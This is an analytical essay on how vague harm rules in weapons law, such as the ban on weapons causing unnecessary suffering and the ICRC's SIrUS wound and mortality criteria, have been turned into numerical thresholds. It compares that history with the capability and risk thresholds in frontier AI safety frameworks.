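# Turning vague legal harm standards into measurable thresholds: weapons law and frontier AI

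## What makes a legal harm standard vague, and what would it mean to measure it?

The law of war forbids weapons that hurt soldiers more than their military purpose warrants. The current text of the rule is Article 35(2) of Additional Protocol I (1977), a treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions of 1949. It covers weapons and methods of warfare "of a nature to cause superfluous injury or unnecessary suffering". The article contains no number, list of weapons or procedure for telling when a weapon violates the rule. Governments and their lawyers must decide this weapon by weapon, and they often disagree.

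A harm standard is a rule that forbids or limits harm in general words and leaves their application to judgement. Lawmakers now write harm standards for artificial intelligence too, using phrases such as "catastrophic risk", and someone then has to decide what an AI model must do in a test before the phrase applies to it. Weapons lawyers faced this problem first, and some of their attempts to put numbers on such words became treaty text, while others failed.

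### Where the words come from

In 1863 the Imperial Russian Army introduced a bullet that exploded on hitting a hard surface, and an 1867 version could also explode on hitting a human body. The danger to troops led the Tsar to invite other states to a military commission in St Petersburg (Daoust, Coupland and Ishoey, 2002, *New wars, new weapons*). In 1868 the delegates signed the *Declaration Renouncing the Use, in Time of War, of Explosive Projectiles*, which lawyers call the St Petersburg Declaration. According to its preamble, the only legitimate object of war is to weaken the enemy's forces, and disabling as many men as possible is enough for that. Arms that "uselessly aggravate the sufferings of disabled men, or render their death inevitable" go beyond this object and therefore offend the laws of humanity.

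The document that set out the standard in its preamble also included a numerical limit, a ban on explosive and incendiary projectiles lighter than 400 grammes, but the standard has lasted better. *The Principle of Superfluous Injury or Unnecessary Suffering* (Henri Meyrowitz, 1994) reports the common view that the ban is out of date while the preamble keeps its full value.

The preamble became a rule through a draft written at a conference in Brussels in 1874 and then the Hague Peace Conference of 1899, which adopted the *Convention with Respect to the Laws and Customs of War on Land*. Article 23(e) of the annexed regulations forbade arms "of a nature to cause superfluous injury". The authentic text was in French and used the term *maux superflus*. States kept that term when they revised the regulations in 1907, but the English translation changed to "calculated to cause unnecessary suffering",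 the version Greenwood quotes in *The Law of Weaponry*. The drafters of 1977 used both "superfluous injury" and "unnecessary suffering", restored "of a nature to", and extended the rule to methods of warfare.

*Maux* is a broad word, meaning something like "evils" or "harms". Meyrowitz argues that it covers needless deaths, and even damage to objects, as well as pain, and that English- and German-speaking lawyers have read the rule too narrowly because their translations kept only the suffering. If the rule is about suffering, the natural measurements are pain, disability and the number of operations a wounded soldier needs. If it also covers deaths, a weapon that kills quickly and painlessly does well on suffering but badly on deaths. The phrase "calculated to" can also mislead, since an English reader can take it to refer to what the designer intended, whereas "of a nature to" refers to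 what the weapon does.

### Clear cases and disputed ones

The British legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart borrowed the term "open texture" from the philosopher Friedrich Waismann to describe how nearly all general words have a core of cases that everyone accepts and a fringe where competent speakers disagree. Hart's example was a rule against vehicles in a park. A car is plainly a vehicle, but roller skates may or may not be, and the word alone doesn't settle the question.

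"Unnecessary suffering" works the same way. *Weapons of a Nature to Cause Superfluous Injury or Unnecessary Suffering*, part of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) study of customary law, lists the weapons that states have at some time cited as causing it. The list includes barbed lances, serrated bayonets, poison, exploding bullets, projectiles full of broken glass, antipersonnel mines, torpedoes that cannot self-destruct, and nuclear weapons. States agree that customary law, which binds them without a treaty, forbids some of these, such as poison, but they disagree about others.

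States also disagree about whether the rule can ban a weapon without a treaty. In the 1996 case on nuclear weapons before the International Court of Justice, France and Russia argued that the rule bans a weapon only once states have chosen to ban it by treaty. Most other states assessed nuclear weapons under the rule itself, and so did the Court. A measurement of suffering could be evidence that a weapon is already illegal on the Court's view, but only an argument for a new treaty on the French and Russian view.

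A numerical threshold can settle borderline cases. Explosive shells of 399 and 401 grammes do much the same thing to a body, but anyone with a scale can tell that the 1868 ban covers only the lighter one. Weighing the shells cannot show whether weight was the right thing to measure.

### Unnecessary compared with what?

The word "unnecessary" also implies a comparison. Meyrowitz points out that suffering is unnecessary only in relation to what is necessary, and asks what it would be necessary for. The International Court of Justice answered in 1996 that unnecessary suffering is "a harm greater than that unavoidable to achieve legitimate military objectives". Applying this definition means measuring both the harm a weapon does and what it achieves for the army that uses it. Surgeons can measure the harm in wound sizes, death rates and permanent disabilities, but nobody has a unit for the military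 advantage, let alone one that can be compared with injuries.

Governments differ even over which comparison to make. According to the ICRC, many states weigh the expected injury against the military advantage and object when the injury is out of proportion. Some, including the United States and the United Kingdom, also consider whether another weapon could do the job. These approaches can give different answers. Suppose a new rifle round stops an enemy soldier exactly as well as the old one but makes a wound twice as large. Judged alone, the round might pass, because stopping an enemy is a considerable military advantage. Compared with the old round, it causes extra injury for no added advantage. If the new round also pierces body armour that defeats the old one, governments have to decide whether that advantage justifies the extra injury, even though the wound measurements are the same.

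The SIrUS criteria are four medical tests that Red Cross experts proposed in 1997 for judging whether a weapon breaks the rule. Justin McClelland, a British Army lawyer who reviewed the legality of land equipment, wrote in *The review of weapons in accordance with Article 36* (2003) that the criteria gave "only half the equation" because they left out military necessity.

Meyrowitz thinks this talk of weighing is a mistake. On Meyrowitz's reading, lawmakers decide once and for all that a weapon's harm is superfluous, and commanders cannot reweigh it. The ban holds even where the weapon would bring a decisive advantage, or where it would cause no needless suffering in the particular case. This is persuasive about weapons that a treaty already names, and it explains why "unnecessary" cannot simply mean "militarily useless", since the law of war makes armies give up advantages they could have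 had. But it only moves the comparison earlier. Whoever judges a new weapon that no treaty mentions still has to weigh its harm against its military advantage.

Inevitable death and inevitable serious permanent disability come closest to being measurable signs of a breach. Several military manuals forbid weapons that make death inevitable, and the ICRC treats the inevitability of serious permanent disability as a relevant factor. Strictly, "inevitable" means a rate of 100 per cent, but hardly any weapon kills or maims everyone it hits. A working threshold would need a lower rate, which can't be derived from the word itself. Meyrowitz makes the broader point that a quantity becomes qualitative once the law uses it, because legal criteria have to define how much is too much.

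### Judging a weapon before anyone has used it

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would forbid its use in some or all circumstances. This examination is called a weapons review. Sweden had already set up an independent body for this purpose in 1974, after criticising how the parties to the Vietnam War used certain weapons. Few other states followed. In 2002, Daoust and colleagues named nine countries with a review procedure.

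The article doesn't specify a method, but the ICRC's *A Guide to the Legal Review of New Weapons* (2006) offers one. The reviewer first checks whether a treaty or custom already restricts the weapon. If none does, the general rules apply, including the prohibition on unnecessary suffering, and the reviewer needs medical evidence on the expected wound size, how many victims are likely to die, and whether the design produces a disability or disfigurement specific to the weapon. If the weapon injures by an unfamiliar mechanism, the reviewer needs further evidence, such as separate estimates of deaths in the field and later in hospital, any lasting psychological change, and whether an ordinary hospital could treat the victims. The reviewer then weighs this evidence against the weapon's military purpose.

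Nearly every item in that evidence is a forecast, because the review comes before the state buys the weapon. There may be no casualties to examine, so the reviewer has to reason from the design, test results and the army's intended use. McClelland explains that a purchase moves from concept through assessment and demonstration to manufacture, and that the lawyer should give written advice at each point where officials decide whether to continue, refining it as trials show what the equipment can do. If the advice isn't timed to those decisions, officials may not consider it properly. The ICRC also wants a fresh review when someone modifies a weapon or when new evidence about its effects emerges.

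The reviewer considers the weapon's normal or expected use and need not foresee every misuse, because people can misuse almost any weapon. This keeps the forecasting manageable. AI developers don't have this limit, because misuse by strangers is a large part of what they have to forecast.

### The same problem with AI models

A frontier AI model is one of the most capable of its time. A frontier safety framework is a developer's published policy for assessing and limiting severe risks from such models, including help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and with advanced cyberattacks. The developer sets thresholds in advance, and when a model reaches one, the developer examines it more closely, adds safeguards or holds it back. In *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, sorted these thresholds by what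 they limit and found that most frameworks at that time relied on descriptions of what a model can do.

Getting from a harm standard to a decision about a model takes four steps, illustrated here with invented figures. The first is to set a harm threshold, the amount of damage above which an outcome counts as severe, such as 1,000 deaths from one event. The second is to set a risk threshold, a limit on the likelihood of harm of that size. For example, releasing the model may add no more than 1 in 10,000 to the yearly chance of such an event. Nobody can measure that probability directly from a model, so the third step is to set a capability threshold, a description of what a model would have to be able to do to raise the risk that far. In this example, the threshold might be the ability to guide a person with ordinary laboratory training through making a lethal and transmissible pathogen.

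The last link is a score in a capability evaluation, a test of what the model can do. The developer might write 100 questions about the laboratory mistakes that usually stop amateurs, and treat the model as having reached the threshold if it answers 60 correctly, roughly what a specialist gets. The score is a proxy measure, something measurable that stands in for what the rule is about.

The result depends heavily on facts outside the model, such as how many people try to make such a pathogen. Suppose that 20 people try each year, that the model raises each one's chance of success from 1 in 100,000 to 3 in 100,000, and that half of all successes would kill more than 1,000 people. The added risk is about 20 × 2/100,000 × 1/2, or 2 in 10,000, which is twice the limit. If only 5 people try, the added risk is half the limit, even though the model and its score are the same.

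Each link can fail. The harm threshold can count the wrong quantity. For example, a limit on deaths misses an attack that leaves 10,000 people disabled. A real case from weapons law is the 1899 ban on dum-dum bullets, which spread open in the body. States banned them because of the large wounds they made, but defined the banned bullets by their construction. *Towards a Determination of Which Weapons Cause "Superfluous Injury or Unnecessary Suffering"* (1998), by the Red Cross surgeon Coupland, points out that a permitted bullet with a higher velocity could make the same wound. The nearest AI equivalent is a threshold on the computing power used for training, which is easy to measure. The Frontier Model Forum recommends it only as a first filter, since dangerous abilities may be present in a small model and absent from a large one.

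The number in the risk threshold can be wrong. Aviation regulators can cap the probability of catastrophic failure per flight hour because they have data on past flights and understand how aircraft fail. AI developers have no comparable history, so the 1 in 10,000 in the example could be ten times too strict or too lax, and no one could tell. Setting the number also requires a judgment about how much danger the benefits are worth, which better data would not settle.

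The problem with the capability threshold is more often the baseline, the existing situation against which added harm is judged. The threshold in the example depends on uplift, which is how much the model improves a person's ability to do the harmful task compared with the tools they already had. Almost any model adds something for a person with no other tools, but a new model may add very little for someone who already has a search engine, textbooks and last year's models. If a developer keeps adding last year's models to the baseline, it could judge every release harmless because each adds only a little risk, even as the total risk climbs. Weapons reviewers face a related problem when they compare a new weapon with lawful ones already in service, because they are assuming that the old weapons are acceptable.

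Sixty correct answers about laboratory mistakes are evidence that the model knows the answers, but they don't show whether an amateur using it could make anything in a laboratory. Testers can also underestimate the model if they fail to draw out what it can do. The risk also depends on the release condition, meaning how people get access to the model: internal use, vetted customers, a public interface, or open weights that anyone can download and alter. The Frontier Model Forum accepts that capability thresholds on their own may miss this context. A weapons reviewer with a similar worry can approve a weapon on condition that the army writes restrictions into its rules of engagement, but a developer that has published a model's weights has no comparable chain of command over the people who run it.

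## How did Red Cross surgeons put numbers on "unnecessary suffering"?

In March 1996 the ICRC held a symposium in Montreux, Switzerland, on the medical profession and the effects of weapons. According to McClelland's summary, the symposium found, among other things, that someone should define objectively which weapons are inherently abhorrent and which cause superfluous injury or unnecessary suffering. The ICRC attempted this in the SIrUS Project, named after the initials of that legal phrase. Experts in medicine, weapons, law and communications worked on the project, and the ICRC published their report in September 1997. Its editor, Robin Coupland, was a surgeon who had operated in Red Cross hospitals in or near the Afghan, Cambodian and Sudanese wars.

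Part of the motive was a recent failure to ban antipersonnel mines. In October 1995, governments meeting in Vienna to review a UN treaty on conventional weapons agreed to a protocol on blinding lasers but not to a mine ban. Campaigners had plenty of evidence of what mines do to people. But, as Coupland (1996) noted in *The Effect of Weapons*, they had been unable to prove that the injuries were superfluous, because the term had no objective definition. Coupland proposed to create one by measuring the effects of ordinary weapons on large groups of people and using them as a baseline. Any weapon that did measurably more harm would break the rule against superfluous injury.

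### The casualty records

The ICRC already had records that its medical division had collected to gauge how much work its hospitals were doing. From January 1991, staff at its hospitals in Peshawar, Quetta, Kabul, Khao I Dang and Lokichokio filled in a form for each war-wounded patient who died or left surgical care. They noted what had caused the injury, how long the patient took to arrive and how large the wound was. They also counted operations, units of blood, days in hospital and leg amputations. By 1997 the forms covered 26,636 people.

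These data weren't collected to study weapons, and they leave out people who died before reaching a hospital. Coupland thought that well under a tenth of the casualties in these wars reached a Red Cross hospital, and that civilians had more trouble than fighters in finding transport. Staff didn't ask whether a patient was a soldier, so that no one could accuse the ICRC of gathering military information. But in an early sample of 17,068 patients, 35 per cent were female, under 16, or men of 50 and over. The rule on unnecessary suffering mainly protects combatants, so a good part of the evidence comes from people it wasn't written for. Bullets probably cause similar wounds in combatants and civilians, but death rates could differ because soldiers tend to be young and fit and some wear body armour.

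### Design and use

A weapon's effects depend partly on its design and partly on how soldiers use it. The experts decided to judge only the foreseeable effects of the design. Coupland illustrates the difference with a rifle. Its design limits the energy a bullet can deposit in a body to about 2,500 joules. How the soldier uses it, such as firing into a crowd or aiming at one person's head, determines who gets hit, how many of them die and how many have limb wounds.

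With a buried antipersonnel mine that explodes underfoot, the design determines much more of the injury. The mine takes off the foot or leg of whoever steps on it, and the army that laid it affects only how many people it injures and who they are. The experts could therefore set aside the best-known complaint about mines, that they injure soldiers and children alike. Other legal rules cover indiscriminate weapons, and the experts were assessing only the injury.

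The experts used ordinary weapons as their baseline. Coupland argued that most people accept that armies will fight with weapons of a certain ferocity, but also think those weapons already cause enough suffering. "Conventional weapon" has no formal definition, so the experts adopted a working definition of weapons in current use that injure by projectiles or non-nuclear explosions and do not foreseeably target a particular part of the body. They excluded buried antipersonnel mines from the baseline, although armies used them widely, because the measured injuries set them apart. The exclusion was defensible on the data, but it partly predetermined the later finding that mines exceed the baseline.

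The ICRC's short film *The SIrUS project* (1998) presented the yardstick as a way to determine what is *not* superfluous injury. Injuries worse than the yardstick are not necessarily superfluous, because that also depends on the military advantage. Governments later emphasized this point.

### From nine proposals to four criteria

Coupland's 1996 draft made nine proposals, several of them numerical. The table compares four of the numerical limits with the records they were based on, which cover patients who reached a Red Cross hospital within 24 hours of injury. Patients who lost a limb to a mine are a rough proxy for people who stepped on a buried one.

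| Measure | Fragments (shells, bombs, grenades) | Bullets | Mine injuries with amputation | Proposed limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths in hospital | 4.2% | 4.9% | 6.4% | 7% |
| Average days in hospital (survivors) | 13.7 | 18.1 | 32.3 | one month |
| Average operations (survivors) | 1.9 | 2.1 | 4.0 | 3 |
| Survivors given blood | 14.2% | 16.4% | 74.9% | 20% |

In every row except the first, the limit falls between the figures for bullets and mines, but the records don't determine exactly where. A limit of 2.5 or 3.5 operations would have separated the two groups just as well.

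The draft also set limits of 25 per cent for deaths in the field and 10 per cent for very large wounds. The remaining proposals, which had no figures, covered inevitable permanent disability, weapons aimed at a specific part of human anatomy or biochemistry, and injuries that a non-specialist hospital could not treat.

By September 1997 the nine had become four. Under the SIrUS criteria, a weapon causes superfluous injury or unnecessary suffering if its design foreseeably produces any one of the following:

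1. a specific disease, a specific abnormal physiological or psychological state, a "specific and permanent disability", or a specific disfigurement;
2. a field mortality above 25 per cent, or a hospital mortality above 5 per cent;
3. "grade 3 wounds as measured by the Red Cross wound classification";
4. "effects for which there is no well recognized and proven treatment".

Criterion 1 depends mostly on the word "specific". Every weapon frightens people, but Coupland counts fear and stress as neither specific nor abnormal. A device built to cause seizures, psychosis or confusion would meet the criterion. So would one that set off the body's hormonal response to injury without injuring anybody. Bullets permanently disable many people, but the disability depends on where they strike, whereas a blinding laser causes the same disability in every victim.

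The limits on operations and transfusions are no longer separate tests, but they remain part of the reasoning behind this criterion. Victims of a weapon that foreseeably disfigured faces would need repeated reconstructive surgery in a specialised hospital. Victims of one that caused internal bleeding would need transfusions, and in a war zone the blood may not have been tested for HIV, hepatitis B or syphilis.

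A weapon that meets criterion 4 usually meets criterion 1 too. No surgeon could repair a laser-damaged retina, even in the best eye hospital. The 1996 version had been stricter, because it asked whether a *non-specialist* facility could treat the injury. Severe burns can be treated, but Coupland had argued in 1996 that the necessary facilities could not be brought within reach of most war victims without enormous expense, so burning weapons would probably have failed the older test. In the 1997 report he listed them under criterion 2, and possibly criterion 1, but not under criterion 4.

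### How surgeons grade a wound

Criterion 3 relies on a scoring system that Red Cross surgeons had devised for their own use. The ICRC's *War Surgery*, a manual for surgeons new to war wounds, sets out a version revised in 2002. The surgeon adds the widths of the entry and exit wounds in centimetres, checks whether the cavity admits two fingers before any cutting, and looks for a badly shattered bone. The grades then run as follows:

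- **Grade 1:** the widths add up to less than 10 cm, and there is no such cavity or serious fracture.
- **Grade 2:** the widths add up to less than 10 cm, but there is a two-finger cavity or a serious fracture.
- **Grade 3:** the widths add up to 10 cm or more, with a two-finger cavity or a serious fracture.

If a bullet enters a thigh through a 1 cm hole, shatters the femur and comes out through a 6 cm hole, the holes total 7 cm and the wound is grade 2. If the exit hole were 9 cm, the total would be 10 cm and the wound would be grade 3. A military rifle bullet is about as long as two fingers are wide, so a cavity two fingers wide means the bullet did more than pass through sideways.

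The grade is a good guide to how much surgery a patient will need, especially for limb wounds, but a poor guide to survival, because even a small hole in the wrong part of the brain can kill. At the ICRC's hospital in Kabul between 1990 and 1992, 14 of 75 patients (18.7 per cent) with grade 1 wounds penetrating the brain or spinal cord died, as did 15 of 70 (21.4 per cent) with grade 2 wounds of this kind. A weapon could therefore be deadly and still do well on criterion 3, which is a reason for having a separate criterion on deaths.

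The same rifle can also produce wounds of any of the three grades. A military bullet usually travels point first for a short distance, then tumbles and releases much of its energy as it turns. The entry and exit wounds may both be small if the bullet leaves the body before tumbling, but the exit wound can be huge if it leaves while tumbling. Because one wound is weak evidence of a weapon's design, the experts looked at proportions across thousands of patients.

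In the 1997 figures, 262 of 3,157 patients with fragment wounds (8.3 per cent) had a grade 3 wound, as did 509 of 5,138 patients with bullet wounds (9.9 per cent). Most of the bullet wounds in the Red Cross hospitals came from the Kalashnikov AK-47, a very ordinary weapon.

Yet criterion 3 names no proportion. Read literally, it covers any weapon that inflicts grade 3 wounds, including the Kalashnikov, which can't be what the experts meant. Coupland's explanation cites the finding that less than 10 per cent of the wounds from ordinary weapons are grade 3, and describes the target as projectiles or waves that would foreseeably exceed this figure by releasing far more energy over a short path. The sensible reading is that the 10 per cent limit of 1996 still applied implicitly. Restoring it to the text would still have left a problem, because the report gives a 95 per cent confidence interval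 for bullets of 9.1 to 10.7 per cent, so the true rate for an ordinary bullet could be above or below the limit. The Swiss government had meanwhile proposed a laboratory test of how large a wound a munition can make, and Coupland suggested that reviewers could use it to apply criterion 3 without waiting for casualties.

### Where 25 per cent and 5 per cent came from

Coupland took the field limit from military medical studies because the Red Cross forms covered only people who reached hospital. The studies found that between 18 and 22 per cent of casualties in wars since the Second World War had died in the field. The limit of 25 per cent is slightly above that range.

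However, the range covers all weapons together, and some are much deadlier than others. The ICRC manual puts the lethality of military rifle bullets at 30 to 40 per cent, compared with about 20 per cent for irregular shell fragments and 10 per cent for grenade fragments. These figures include people who die later in hospital. If 30 per cent of people shot with rifles die in total, and 4.6 per cent of those who reach hospital die there, then about 26.6 per cent of those shot die in the field, which is over the limit. The manual also gives a looser figure for rifles of one death in every three or four wounded, and a rifle would pass at the lower end of that range. Coupland wrote in 1996 that a rifle kills about a quarter of the people it hits. On any of these estimates, the most common lawful weapon in the world is close to the limit or over it.

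The hospital limit had two sources. In the military studies, between 2.5 and 4.5 per cent of casualties died after reaching medical care. In the 1997 Red Cross records, for patients admitted within 24 hours, the death rates were:

| Cause of injury | Patients | Deaths | Hospital mortality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fragments | 2,926 | 118 | 4.0% |
| Bullets | 2,706 | 124 | 4.6% |
| Mine injuries with amputation | 890 | 55 | 6.2% |
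| Burns | 102 | 19 | 18.6% |

Coupland describes the 25 and 5 per cent limits as on the conservative side of the established baseline. This is hard to accept for the hospital limit. The two sources measure different things, because the military figure is a share of all casualties, including those who died in the field. If 200 of 1,000 casualties die in the field and 45 more die in hospital, the hospital deaths are 4.5 per cent of all casualties but 5.6 per cent of the 800 who reached hospital. In that case, the upper end of the military range is already above the 5 per cent limit.

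The sample is also too small to establish that an ordinary rifle is under the 5 per cent limit. The observed death rate is 124/2,706, or 4.58 per cent. If the 2,706 bullet patients are treated as a random sample of everyone who might arrive at such a hospital with a bullet wound, the standard error is the square root of (0.0458 × 0.9542 / 2,706), or about 0.40 percentage points. The 95 per cent interval, 1.96 standard errors either side of the observed rate, is roughly 3.8 to 5.4 per cent. At the same death rate, the ICRC would have needed about 9,600 bullet patients, three and a half times as many, to bring the top of the interval below 5 per cent.

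The same calculation gives about 4.6 to 7.8 per cent for mine amputations, a range that also includes the limit. Only burns are clearly above it, at about 11 to 26 per cent. Burns also accounted for the overall difference between the groups in Coupland's own statistical test, where death rates for fragments, bullets and mine injuries of all kinds did not differ significantly.

The 1996 limit of 7 per cent would have left bullets a wider margin than the new limit of 5 per cent. In the smaller set of records that Coupland had then, 121 of 2,432 bullet patients had died, and one more death would have taken bullets past 5 per cent. Mine amputations, at just over 6 per cent, were under the old hospital limit but over the new one.

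Mortality also depends on things that weapons designers don't control, such as how fast the wounded reach a surgeon. Between 1991 and mid-1993, 5.5 per cent of patients who reached ICRC hospitals within six hours died there, compared with 2.3 per cent of those who took more than three days. The rate was lower in the slower group because the worst injured had died on the way and were counted as field deaths. Faster evacuation can therefore push a weapon over the hospital limit while saving lives overall. Better medicine has also lowered hospital mortality, which fell among American casualties from 7.6 per cent in the First World War to 4.5 per cent in the Second and 2.5 per cent in Vietnam. The weapons of 1917 would therefore have failed a test that those of 1967 passed easily.

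Coupland had anticipated part of this objection. Red Cross hospitals offered basic surgery without specialists, but this was often better than the care otherwise available in countries at war. On that view, arguing that advanced care would reduce the suffering was no use, because hardly any victims would receive it. This is a fair reason to measure weapons against a basic hospital, but it doesn't remove the effects of distance and delay, which vary between wars even when the hospitals are alike.

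How soldiers use a weapon can matter even more. On 28 August 1995, shelling of the Markale market in Sarajevo, minutes from two hospitals, killed or wounded 104 people. According to the ICRC manual, 33 died before they could reach a surgeon and 9 died afterwards. Field mortality was therefore 32 per cent, and hospital mortality was 13 per cent among the 71 who arrived alive. Judged on that day alone, an ordinary shell would fail both halves of criterion 2. The experts' remedy was to average over many battles, which works only for weapons that armies have already used for years.

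### Which weapons would fail

Coupland reviewed existing weapons and reported that every weapon that states had already prohibited met at least one criterion. The report also covered several weapons that were then under legal review or that disgusted the public.

| Weapon | Criteria that apply |
|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons | 1, possibly 2 and 4 |
| Exploding bullets | 2 and 3 |
| Dum-dum bullets | 3, possibly 2 |
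| Blinding lasers | 1 and 4 |
| Buried antipersonnel mines | 1, 2 and 3 |
| Burning weapons | 2, possibly 1 |
| Nuclear weapons | 1, 2 and 4 |

The match with existing bans is encouraging, but it is weaker evidence for the criteria than it looks. The experts knew which weapons the law prohibited when they wrote the criteria, so the two lists were likely to agree. For most of these weapons, they also had no casualty figures and had to reason from the weapon's design. Even the figure for burns is indirect, because the forms recorded burns from any cause, such as a burning fuel tank, and not only from weapons meant to burn people. On nuclear weapons, the report noted only that burns and radiation sickness would meet the criteria.

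New weapons would have been a better test, and the experts had these in mind all along. Armies were looking at chemicals, beams and other devices that their promoters called "non-lethal". Coupland distrusted the label because finding the dose that disables a person for an hour also reveals the dose that disables them permanently. Troops would also probably use such devices together with guns, making a dazed enemy easier to shoot. An agent that knocked people out briefly and left no lasting effects was harder to judge, and Coupland conceded that it was arguable whether criteria 1 and 4 applied. The Chemical Weapons Convention already forbade using such an agent in war.

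Defenders of blinding lasers argued that blinding a soldier is kinder than killing one. Coupland replied that this compares the laser with a weapon that always kills, which no ordinary weapon does. If a rifle kills about 25 of every 100 soldiers it hits, most of the other 75 will keep their sight. A laser that worked as intended would blind nearly all of the 100. The rifle is the right comparison, but casualty records can't settle which weapon is worse, because that depends on how one weighs permanent blindness against death.

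The experts made one explicit exception, for weapons meant to stop a tank or sink a ship. These weapons have to be very destructive, and the crew inside may suffer terrible injuries and a high death rate. The crew has the same legal protection as other soldiers, and criterion 2 would seem to apply. But Coupland concluded that it could not be decisive here, "because of the military need to use such weapons". The exception didn't extend to criterion 1, so an energy beam that gave the crew epileptic convulsions would still fail.

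This result is reasonable, but to reach it Coupland had to consider what the weapon was for and whether an army could manage without it, as well as the death rates. If military need can excuse a high death rate in a tank crew, it is difficult to explain why a reviewer should ignore that need when the target is an infantryman in body armour.

### The doctors' endorsement

The experts wanted professional bodies to endorse the criteria before states took them up. The World Medical Association (1996), in a statement it has since rescinded, said that the legal terms were undefined and that the law needed objective criteria to be effective. In *World's Doctors Reach Historic Decision About Weapons*, the association promised to support criteria that could help stop the development, manufacture, sale and use of weapons.

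In October 1998 it asked its members to formally endorse the SIrUS Project. By April 1999, thirteen national medical associations and sixteen other medical institutions had done so.

It was not entirely clear what they were endorsing. In one place Coupland offers the criteria as a means to determine which weapons cause superfluous injury, which suggests that the criteria alone settle the question. Elsewhere the criteria only separate the effects of ordinary weapons from those of others, and "legal and moral judgement can then be applied to this distinction". Doctors can vouch for wound sizes and death rates, but they have no special authority over how much injury a military advantage can justify. The narrower reading did not require them to decide that.

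Some doctors might also have worried that drawing a line between acceptable and unacceptable injuries would make the profession seem to approve of the acceptable ones. Coupland answered that the project aimed to prevent particular kinds of injury, and that it would fail if people rejected it for falling short of total disarmament. The World Medical Association guarded against seeming to approve of any injuries in its endorsement, the *WMA Resolution on the SIrUS Project*. It congratulated the ICRC and its experts, but insisted that from a medical point of view no injury or suffering inflicted by weapons is acceptable, even if lawyers call it necessary.

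## Why did governments reject the Red Cross criteria?

The medical associations that endorsed the SIrUS criteria could not put them into effect. Article 36 leaves weapons reviews to states, so the ICRC had to persuade governments, and it tried at three meetings between May 1999 and January 2001. Governments agreed that states should review new weapons more carefully but did not accept the criteria as the way to do it.

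### Three meetings

In May 1999 the ICRC invited government lawyers and military and civilian doctors to discuss the project, and afterwards it rewrote the proposal. Under the new version, a reviewer would first establish whether a weapon's design would cause any effect on a list adapted from the criteria. If so, the reviewer would weigh the weapon's military usefulness against those effects, then ask whether another lawful weapon could reasonably do the same job without causing them.

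The ICRC also removed the mortality limits, the project's most prominent numbers, from the list more than a year before governments rejected the test. It replaced the limit of 25 per cent in the field with inevitable or nearly inevitable death, and the limit of 5 per cent in hospital with a high death rate, without giving a figure for "high".

The ICRC took this version to Geneva, where states and Red Cross and Red Crescent organisations met for their 27th international conference between 31 October and 6 November 1999. The conference encouraged states to set up procedures for checking the legality of their weapons and to exchange information about them "wherever possible". It added that states and the ICRC "may engage consultations" to promote such procedures. McClelland notes that it also encouraged states to engage with the SIrUS Project for help. None of this committed states to the criteria.

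The last meeting took place in Jongny-sur-Vevey, Switzerland, from 29 to 31 January 2001. Isabelle Daoust's *ICRC Expert Meeting on Legal Reviews of Weapons and the SIrUS Project* (2001) lists 20 participating states, including all five permanent members of the UN Security Council. The list includes none of the countries where the ICRC had collected its casualty records. The project's specific proposals were "not broadly accepted", as Daoust and colleagues later wrote, although all the experts acknowledged that states should carry out Article 36.

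According to the ICRC, the experts at Jongny did agree that the effects of explosives, projectiles and burns were familiar, and that weapons injuring in unfamiliar ways needed particularly rigorous reviews. This is close to Coupland's own division between ordinary weapons and the rest, except that the experts counted burns as familiar, while burning weapons had failed criterion 2. Daoust and colleagues were still grouping incendiary weapons with lasers in 2002.

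### Parks's version of events

W. Hays Parks, a US Army lawyer who had represented the United States in these discussions, gave the bluntest account of the project's end. He gave it in a talk to a small-arms industry symposium in August 2001, published that year as *Annual Report on International Efforts to Prohibit Military Small Arms*. According to Parks, the ICRC had tried to "wrest responsibility" for judging weapons from governments, and experts at the 1999 and 2001 meetings "roundly condemned" the project as militarily, legally, historically, scientifically and medically flawed. He said the ICRC then "reallocated its priorities" and let the project lapse.

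Parks was a party to the quarrel, and said that these were personal views. In the same talk, Parks celebrated the ICRC's retreat from a challenge to a .50-calibre round and called a completed legal review "money in the bank". Parks was still hostile in 2010. *W. Hays Parks and the Law of War*, a respectful profile by Adams, a US Air Force lawyer, describes Parks's attack that year, subtitled "No Mandate, No Expertise, and Legally Incorrect", on a different ICRC study.

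Other records confirm the outcome and some of the reasons. The ICRC's side conceded that the proposals lacked broad support, and McClelland reports both legal and medical criticism at Jongny. But McClelland, who shared the main legal objection, also wrote that the initiative was broadly welcomed for drawing attention to legal reviews and the scientific evidence they need, which is hard to reconcile with "roundly condemned". The ICRC's supposed explanation about its priorities rests on Parks's word. Whether the ICRC was trying to take a decision away from governments is a matter of interpretation, though the project's own documents help to settle it.

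### Military necessity

According to McClelland, the objection that caused the most unease at Jongny was that the criteria ignored military necessity. The objection is right about the 1997 text. Coupland had already had to set criterion 2 aside for weapons used against tanks and ships because armies need them. The objection is much weaker against the 1999 version, under which the reviewer had to weigh military usefulness and consider alternatives. McClelland's criticism addresses the four original criteria.

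The 1999 version had a different gap. The weighing started only if a weapon caused one of the listed effects, so a weapon with ordinary effects could pass even if the suffering it caused had no military purpose, which is the clearest breach of the rule. In 1980 states had banned weapons that injure mainly by fragments that X-rays cannot detect. A plastic fragment takes a surgeon longer to find, but it needn't make the wound larger or deadlier, and surgeons know how to remove it once they find it. The four criteria probably don't cover these weapons, and Coupland leaves them out when matching existing bans to the criteria.

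Armies do collect evidence on military usefulness. McClelland explains that before a purchase, analysts test the new equipment in simulated battles and compare it with what it would replace. The reviewer then weighs the improvement against any increase in injury. A simulation might show that a new shell stops an attack with a fifth fewer rounds, but someone still has to decide how many extra amputations that improvement would justify.

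Under Parks's preferred test, as Adams describes it, a weapon is lawful unless the suffering it causes is "clearly disproportionate to the intended objective". The word "clearly" makes a weapon lawful in doubtful cases, but the test doesn't specify anything for a reviewer to measure.

### Which casualties the records counted

The ICRC's patients came from a few wars in or near poor countries. Of the 8,295 patients with bullet or fragment wounds in Coupland's table of wound grades, 62 per cent had been shot. In wars between large armies, artillery has usually caused more wounds than bullets have.

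This matters less than it might seem for the hospital figures, because the ICRC reported bullets and fragments separately. Coupland could also reply that the experts added data from military publications, which covered other armies and better-equipped medical services. Those publications also supplied the field mortality figures. Coupland stresses how constant those figures are across categories of ordinary weapons, but the ICRC's surgical manual gives a much higher mortality for rifle bullets than for shell fragments. If the manual is right, a war's overall death rate depends heavily on the mix of weapons.

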